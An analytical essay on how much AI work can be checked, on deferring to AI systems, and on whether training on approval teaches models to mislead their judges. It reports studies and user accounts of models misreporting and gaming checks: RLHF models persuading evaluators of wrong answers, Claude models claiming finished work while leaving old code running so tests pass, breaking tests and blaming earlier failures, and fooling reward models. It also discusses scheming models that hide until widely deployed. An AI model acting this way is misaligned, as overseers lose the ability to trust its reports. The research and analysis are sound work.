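Eventually, people might leave even that decision to AI systems. In a Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt describes full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He considers it very risky to do this in a hurry and would much rather have more time, but he expects the alternatives to become less practical as AI improves.

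Before people can safely defer to them, AI systems must not be scheming or trying to seize power, and they must remain open to correction by the people or institutions in charge. They must also do several things well:

- improve the alignment of their successors;
- strengthen abilities that might otherwise lag behind, such as reasoning about confusing questions with little feedback;
- deal with outside dangers, including rival AI projects and terrorism;
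- gain more time for safety work when they need it;
- decide when to prioritise safety and when to build more capable systems.

The systems wouldn't have to be perfect at any of this. Greenblatt hopes that if they start out good enough, they will make each new generation better aligned and wiser, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but isn't sure how hard it would be to reach. He suggests aiming for systems that match the best human experts in safety research and judgment, and stay that reliable through the equivalent of decades of work. He would rather defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming.

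To find out whether a system is ready, Greenblatt would first try to rule out anything that could make behavioural tests misleading, such as scheming or acting differently when tested. Developers would then build tests of the system's alignment and abilities, and improve the system without training it merely to pass them. These tests would have to predict how it would do work that nobody can check. For systems that start out well enough, he puts the chance of successfully managing the risks above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

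That figure, like the ten favourable results, depends on an assumption that somebody has to judge, in this case that the systems started out well enough. Greenblatt doesn't expect developers in a hurry to be confident of this. They would have to compare their best guesses about deferring and about the alternatives, and as time ran out, deferring might look better even if it was extremely risky.

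## How much valuable work can be checked, and where the stakes lie

The share of tasks that a program can check may differ greatly from those tasks' share of economic value or possible harm. For example, a laboratory spends very little of its working time deciding whether to trust an AI system, and far more writing code, much of which programs can check. So optimists, who tend to emphasise how much work can be checked, and critics, who emphasise how badly the rest could go wrong, can both be right.

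### Three shares of the same work

Suppose an AI company does 100 pieces of work in a month, and only its bug fixes have a reliable checker.

| Work | Can a program check it? | Value | Expected harm from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 bug fixes | Yes | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| 9 research reports | No | $180,000 | $9,000 |
| 1 decision to release a model | No | $120,000 | $800,000 |

Expected harm is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. For the release decision, a 1% chance of causing $80 million of damage gives an expected harm of $800,000. Checkable work then makes up 90% of the tasks, 75% of the value and 10% of the expected harm.

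A colleague might accept every other figure but put the chance of a disastrous release at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm from that decision would then fall to $8,000, and the checkable share of the harm would rise to 84%. The two people disagree only about this probability, which is very hard to check, so better measurements of which tasks are checkable and what they are worth wouldn't settle their argument.

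### Rating occupations

To estimate how many tasks can be checked, researchers usually start with O\*NET, the American database of occupational tasks. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate 17,951 of its tasks by how easily developers could use reinforcement learning to train AI to do them. Tasks that require a body, 43.9% of those scored, got zero. The model rated the other 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how easily a computer could simulate the setting. For verification, 1 meant that only rare experts could judge the work and they would disagree, and 10 meant that a program could check the work conclusively. The average verification score was 5.2, the second lowest of the eight dimensions.

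Converting an average rating into a share of checkable tasks requires an arbitrary threshold. Among tasks that don't require a body, at least a quarter count as checkable if the threshold is 7, and at least half if it is 5. The ratings also include checks by AI judges and rubrics, and methods that might plausibly exist within five years, so fewer tasks would pass a stricter test that required a program to do the checking. Two other language models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, but nobody has yet compared the rankings with the jobs that AI takes over.

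The overall index somewhat supports the idea that senior work is harder to train for. It averages 42.9 for mid-level positions and 34.2 for executives, the lowest of any level. The model rated each task in the context of its occupation, so a legal secretary's letters could score higher than a chief executive's. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between the index and pay after accounting for seniority, so valuable work isn't generally the hardest to train for.

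Counting the tasks that consist of judging would not show what share of work can't be checked either. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores 19,265 O\*NET tasks by whether they involve doing something or evaluating it, and treats this as separate from whether the work is routine. Checking a document against a fixed standard, for example, is evaluation, but a program may be able to do it.

Commercial estimates need more caution. A company that sells experts' judgments as training data benefits if customers believe a claim such as "90% of expertise is not verifiable", and such a figure means little without a list of tasks and a rule for classifying them. A data vendor can also benefit from the opposite claim. Snorkel AI, for example, hosts a benchmark of 122 professional workflows with verifiable outcomes. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model passes 45.9% of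 these workflows, which cover 55 sub-industries. Checkable tasks therefore exist in many professions, but the benchmark can't show how common they are because it includes only such tasks.

### Experts as graders

Benchmarks of paid work give a better idea of how people check valuable work in practice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these, other experts compared unlabeled AI and human versions. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Newer models are much more capable, but the results on grading depend less on which models were tested.

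Two experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other didn't. If there were no ties, every comparison had a right answer, and experts made mistakes independently, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which on the same assumptions makes it right about 75% of the time. If experts share some mistakes, they are right less than 82% of the time, and the grader's accuracy could be higher or lower than 75%, depending on whether it shares those mistakes. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers.

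The Remote Labor Index, on which the best score had reached about 16% by July 2026, also relies on human graders. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that they tried writing a rubric for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They judged automatic grading infeasible because evaluators have to open many kinds of files and sometimes learn new skills while grading.

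Their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but they were judging mostly bad work. The best AI system at launch completed only 2.5% of the projects. Two people who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The evaluators weren't guessing, but their high agreement doesn't show how well they would agree on work that was nearly good enough.

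The projects also show that a system can complete a large share of the tasks and earn a much smaller share of the money. Half of the 240 projects cost $200 or less, and all of them together cost about $144,000. A system that completed only the cheaper half would therefore earn at most $24,000, or 17% of the total.

Both benchmarks leave out much of the work that the critics' third premise is about. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that involve dealing with other people. GDPval's prompts explain what the client wants, and when researchers removed some of that context, GPT-5 did worse. Even for well-specified paid work, researchers at leading organisations preferred human graders. That supports the first premise, but it doesn't show how much of the economy's other work is harder to check.

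### When the uncheckable tenth takes most of the time

A small uncheckable share can still limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them on checkable work, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The checkable work now takes nine days and the rest still takes ten, for a total of 19. In general,

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

where p is the share of the original time spent on checkable work and s is how much faster that work becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Here the whole project runs about 5.3 times faster, and the uncheckable tenth takes up about 53% of the time. If the checkable part became a hundred times faster, the project would run 9.2 times faster and people would spend 92% of it on the uncheckable part. The project can never run more than ten times faster unless that part speeds up too.

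Review has a similar effect in GDPval. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than an expert, so its version took about 4.5 minutes. But it beat the professional's version only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61%, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

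which is only about 1.1 times faster than working alone. Asking the model again after each failure raises this to 1.4. Even an instant, flawless model would make the work only 3.7 times faster if somebody still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that review should get quicker with practice, and that their comparison leaves out the time people spend reviewing human work.

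### What one company stopped reading

These calculations assume that people keep reviewing as carefully as before, but they may not. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes.

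| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company accepted about the same proportion of changes as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Optimists could take this to mean that much of the old review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They had no independent measure of quality, and the company had unusually generous access to AI tools.

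Evidence on how often people review AI-written code in public software projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects run by AI developers and other organisations that do AI work. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for changes with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors used AI than with how reviewers treated AI-written code.

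More code also doesn't mean proportionately more software for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found, in data on more than 100,000 developers, that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%. Releases rose by only 30%, according to a summary MIT Sloan published in September 2026. The number of new apps in four major marketplaces rose moderately, but their total use didn't.

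Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value this low means that extra AI effort achieves little unless human effort also increases. As an illustration, suppose both kinds of effort start at 1 and matter equally. In a standard economic model with that elasticity,

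output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. The human effort in this research includes more than checking, however, so the result doesn't show that review alone caused the bottleneck. Low demand could also explain why people didn't use more software.

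### Why a firm might skip the check

Economic models differ on how long such bottlenecks will last. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a model by Farboodi and colleagues in which doing a task produces data, the data improves the AI system, and the better system does more of the task. Verifiable tasks give the most useful data, so automation advances fastest there. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats people's capacity to verify what AI systems have done as the scarce input. In its model, the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power and knowledge grow, but verification stays expensive because it takes human time and has to wait for feedback.

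| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger comes from work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm may profit from using it unchecked while others bear the harm. Suppose a $100 review would prevent a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage, of which the firm would pay only $5,000. The review would save society an expected $500 but save the firm only $50, so the firm would skip it. If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would pay for the review.

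Catalini and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the supply of future reviewers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks that AI will take over. They predict that the gap will widen, but this depends on verification staying expensive. Mathematics is a counterexample, because the cost of formalising proofs is falling, and AI critics may make other work cheaper to review. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. Their model doesn't show whether this happens often enough to support their forecast, which is an empirical question.

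### High stakes in checkable work

The critics' fourth premise is about harm, which may have little to do with what a task is worth. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures in GDPval as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 failed at most 61% of the time, so at most about 1.8% of its results were catastrophic. The average task would have cost $361 in expert pay. If 1.8% of results were catastrophic and those mistakes cost more than about $20,000 on average, the expected loss per task would exceed that pay, and using the model without review would lose money even if it were free. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out such losses.

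Some of the highest-stakes work is also easy to check. In cyber operations, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) either gives the attacker access or doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of such work. Chip designers can test a circuit extensively in simulation before manufacture, and the mistakes they miss can be very expensive. A division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in the mid-1990s. Nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers also score above the median on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, partly because their work has verifiable outcomes.

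Much unverifiable work has low stakes. No program can determine which of two wedding speeches is better, but choosing the worse one might only mean that the guests laugh less. Musicians and curators score low on the index for similar reasons. So the fact that people must judge something by taste or experience is no evidence that a mistake would have serious consequences.

The fourth premise, that uncheckable work carries the highest stakes, fails as a general claim. Much of the danger in a reactor or a chip comes from technical errors that simulators and tests can catch. Critics can reply that checkers cover only part of the high-stakes work. That is a good reply for cyber operations, where a technically perfect attack can still be a terrible decision, because a test can show that an exploit works but not whether a government should use it or how the target will retaliate.

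### Whether mistakes come to light in time

Irreversibility might be a better sign of dangerous work than the lack of a reliable checker. No reliable checker exists for choosing a logo or for releasing a model's parameters, but the release deserves far more care because a company can replace an unpopular logo and can't recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Irreversibility isn't enough by itself, though. Sending a birthday card is irreversible but low-stakes, and a chip design is expensive to correct after manufacture but much easier to test beforehand than most policies.

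A decision can also be reversible in principle but hard to reverse in practice. A government could repeal its chip export ban at any time, but it would need some reason to think the ban was a mistake. In the earlier example, the ban was worthwhile only if it delayed the rival for long enough, and no later event would reveal whether it had. The government might therefore keep the ban for years even if it was a mistake.

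A simple formula separates these considerations:

expected loss = e × (1 − d) × (r × t + F)

Here e is the chance of a mistake, d is the chance that a check catches it before anyone acts, r is the ongoing harm per month, t is the number of months until someone notices and corrects the mistake, and F is the harm that nobody can undo. Checkers raise d, quick feedback shortens t, and reversible choices keep F small. A mistake that costs $1 million a month does about $33,000 of damage if someone corrects it within a day, but $36 million if it goes unnoticed for three years.

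By this measure, the three kinds of work in the critics' argument differ a good deal. A poor direction in capabilities research can waste months of computing time, but the laboratory can change course once it sees disappointing scores. Strategy and policy vary more. A badly designed subsidy mostly costs money until someone repeals it, whereas advice that helps start a war does irreversible harm. A wrong overall safety assessment could pass a weak check, go unnoticed for a long time and cause an enormous, permanent loss, so the fourth premise is strongest for safety assessments.

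Developers can try to make releases easier to reverse by first giving a model to, say, a thousand users and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This would limit the harm from faults that appear early and openly, but a scheming model could behave well until it had spread too widely to withdraw.

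## When reliance on judgment becomes exploitation of the judge

The critics' fifth premise is that under optimisation pressure, models learn to exploit approval. If it is right, a reviewer will make more mistakes about a trained model's work than her past record suggests. Human fallibility alone doesn't establish this premise. Juries convict some innocent people, research funders back projects that fail, and company boards approve bad mergers, yet all of them keep relying on fallible judgment without collapsing.

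People also adapt to their judges. A barrister learns which arguments move juries, and grant applicants learn what reviewers like to read. But they learn slowly, since a barrister with 20 jury trials a year gets only 600 verdicts in 30 years, each from a different jury. A training run that scores 16 answers to each of 100 questions at every step collects 1.6 million verdicts in a thousand steps. If one reward model issues all of them, a trick that works on it once will probably work every time. Courts also have an opposing lawyer who gains by exposing the trick, a right of appeal, and a profession that can expel lawyers who lie. Debate and critique are attempts to add something like the opposing lawyer to AI training.

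### Acting, choosing and training

The amount of pressure depends on what people do with their approval. Suppose an AI system writes 100 policy memos, and half of them contain a serious flaw. A reviewer passes every sound memo and catches 80% of the flawed ones, so she accepts 50 sound memos and 10 flawed ones. About 17% of the accepted memos are therefore flawed. A minister who simply acts on an accepted memo runs that risk. It may be too high, but it stays the same from one batch to the next, because acting on a memo doesn't change how the system writes.

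Choosing among outputs can raise the risk even without any training. Suppose one memo in twenty has a flaw that makes it more attractive than any sound memo, such as a promised benefit with no mention of the cost. A reviewer who forwards a memo at random has a 5% chance of forwarding one with such a flaw. If she reads twenty memos and forwards the one she likes best, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only one memo in a thousand had such a flaw, the chance would be about 2%.

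Training on approval goes further, because the reviewer's verdicts change what the system writes next. Flaws that she catches earn nothing and become rarer, while flaws that she misses earn the full reward. Suppose that after training, half of the memos are still flawed, but the flaws are now mostly of kinds that she catches only 20% of the time. She accepts 50 sound memos and 40 flawed ones, so about 44% of the accepted work is flawed. In general,

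flawed share of accepted work = f(1 − c) / [(1 − f) + f(1 − c)]

where f is the share of all work that is flawed and c is the share of flaws that she catches.

Her approval rate has risen from 60% to 90%, but the system produces just as many flawed memos as before. Anyone who looked only at approval would conclude that the system had improved enormously.

Real training usually reduces flaws as well. In this example, the flawed share of all memos would have to fall from 50% to 20% to bring the flawed share of accepted memos back to its original 17%. If it fell further, the reviewer would accept a smaller share of flawed memos than when she started. So the dispute is partly about whether the number of flaws falls faster than the reviewer's ability to catch them.

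A minister can also be exposed to this effect without training a system herself. If the system she uses learned from other people's approval, and she overlooks the same flaws they did, her risk may already be 44% rather than 17%.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models that are tiny by current standards. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to solve programming problems. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

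For the stories, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could read the story as they did so. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

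| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

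The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. If half of the programs were wrong and evaluators accepted every correct one, the formula above, applied to the programming figures, gives a rise from 23% to 32% in the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

After training, the story model backed up wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

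In the programming task, the reward came from automated tests rather than human approval. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The result is therefore also a warning about weak tests, because a model that learns to pass a few easy ones can mislead people who would have run much the same tests.

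### The missing stories

The most serious challenge to these results came from researchers who had wanted to build on them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

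They then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether people would still have been misled. They found less severe problems in the programming task, where about 35% of the prompts were cut short, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

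An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long document either. The critics pointed out that the team's published paper mentioned neither choice.

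The critique makes a convincing case that the story task is a poor test of ordinary RLHF, but the task's faulty set-up resembles the work that critics of verifiable rewards worry about. The model couldn't work out the right answer and the judge couldn't check it, so the main way left for the model to increase its reward was to argue more persuasively. Once it was possible for the model to find the right answer, training taught it to do so. This suggests that exploitation is most likely on tasks that are too hard for both the model and its judge.

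However, a model that can find the right answer may still learn to give wrong ones. In the Google DeepMind debate experiment, the model could solve most of its mathematics problems, but long training against a weaker judge alone lowered its accuracy.

### Overselling on hard research tasks

Controlled experiments cover short tasks with known answers. For longer work that is harder to check, the most detailed account is the April 2026 Redwood Research essay in which Greenblatt described models overselling their work and warned about delayed rewards. He relies mainly on his own heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and on reports from other users. He often runs the models unsupervised for long periods on research tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming. The essay has no control group or systematic count of failures, and Greenblatt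 often can't tell whether a failure shows bad incentives or a lack of ability.

His examples are still informative. He asked Opus 4.5 to change a program so that people could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages, but reported that the job was done.

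The models rarely lied outright. They didn't volunteer that they had left instructions unfinished, but if Greenblatt asked whether they had completed them all, they typically said at once that they hadn't.

Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer too, even when Greenblatt had told it which kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the AI cheated and exaggerated could look better than honest ones, so the reviewer's ratings were a surprisingly poor guide to progress. Running several copies of a model and keeping the best-rated result might therefore select for cheating. Greenblatt estimates that he fixed about 80% of one problem and half of another with prompts and checks designed for those problems.

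Greenblatt suspects that this behaviour comes mainly from poor grading in training, which could easily produce it. If a grader notices a botched step but not a missing one, a model scores higher by leaving out the difficult parts and not saying so. One reader made the more general point that training can't favour real success over apparent success when the grader can't tell them apart, and that apparent success usually takes less effort.

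Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a new model that handles the old tasks honestly wouldn't show that either was correct. He expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking isn't much easier than doing the work. Strategy and conceptual alignment research fit that description.

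### Disagreement, and newer models

Readers disagreed more about what these failures mean than about whether they happen. One reader, who works at an AI company, thought Greenblatt had left out the good news that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked. This reader added that the models don't seem to scheme or deliberately game their training, though many people had feared models this capable would. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it only mildly reassuring, because he had already thought scheming unlikely at this level of ability.

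Other readers thought the problem was familiar, since employees also make their work look better than it is, and a model may be easier to correct than a large organisation. Another reader questioned whether the failures came from misalignment or just from limited ability. The answer matters for the fifth premise. If the models are merely careless or confused, more capable ones should do better even with the same graders, but if they have learned what graders miss, more capable ones may get better at exploiting it.

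Some readers added their own evidence. A programmer wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed it had already been failing. A researcher built a word game in which each pair of words had to form a common phrase. Models learned to fool the reward model by stressing that their phrases were common, even when they weren't, and usually didn't mention this in their reasoning. The game is a toy example, but the researcher knew what the training had rewarded.

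Evidence about newer models is thin and mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is the developer's own broad judgment and doesn't measure how often the model oversells difficult work. Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less aligned in use than he would have expected from their system cards, though he attributes part of the difference to the unusual way he uses them.

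OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks more often than its predecessors did. Greenblatt also complained of models that declare a problem impossible when it probably isn't. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent running the later Opus 4.8 similarly gave up its search early.

### More persuasive than champion debaters

A model that oversells its work is more dangerous if it is also good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. The debaters had picked the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about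 something else, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

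The AI systems apparently won by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

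This study doesn't show that AI can mislead an expert who is trying to find errors. Its experts were the persuaders, and they were persuading online survey participants who weren't reviewing anyone's work and had no particular reason to check the claims. A change of mind about a policy also isn't necessarily a mistake. The study's closest evidence on expertise is that AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0.

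AI's influence on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections held long after a conversation, but less so for release approvals, because a reviewer who is only briefly persuaded may still approve a release that same day.

The results suggest that if AI persuades by producing claims faster than people can examine them, reviewers should limit the length of what they read, as the DeepMind team did with its critiques, and check claims one at a time. But a long safety assessment may be hard to shorten without leaving out evidence.

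### Whether honesty carries over

Optimists can reply that checkable tasks also give models a lot of practice at being right. Running a program exposes false claims about what it does. A model that has learned not to make false claims about programs might not make them in a policy memo either, even if the minister reading it could never catch them.

Checkable tasks don't reward honesty automatically, though. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model that admits it doesn't know earns no more than one that guesses wrong. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains by guessing, and by presenting the guess as an answer. Developers can change this by taking away a point for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then earns an average of

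p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is better than the zero it gets for admitting ignorance only when p is above 50%. The Brier score used to train forecasters goes further and rewards accurate statements of confidence. So training can reward honesty wherever answers exist, but only if developers choose a reward that does so.

There is less evidence on whether the habit then spreads to uncheckable work than on whether skill does. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the methods that best reduced deception in small models also worked on an unseen benchmark. That favours the optimists, but deception could be scored on the unseen benchmark too. Greenblatt's models usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked, so they were still somewhat honest even on his hardest tasks. But their extensive training on checkable tasks hadn't taught them to volunteer the information. He reports that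 training intended to give models a good character hadn't solved the problem either.

In his replies to readers, Greenblatt said that what models learn in training was narrower and more tied to its context than he had expected at this level of ability. If he is right, a model trained to be honest about code may not be honest in policy memos. Bad grading would also do less damage, since a model that learned to oversell research might not oversell its other work. But the overselling would still affect research, including research on whether AI systems are safe.

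Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model difficult work that contains a known flaw, asking it to continue or summarise the work, and counting how often it mentions the flaw without being asked. They could then train one copy to report errors honestly on checkable tasks and see whether it mentions the flaw more often than a copy without that training. The test only works with flaws that somebody has already found, so a good result would not show how the model behaves when nobody else knows what is wrong.
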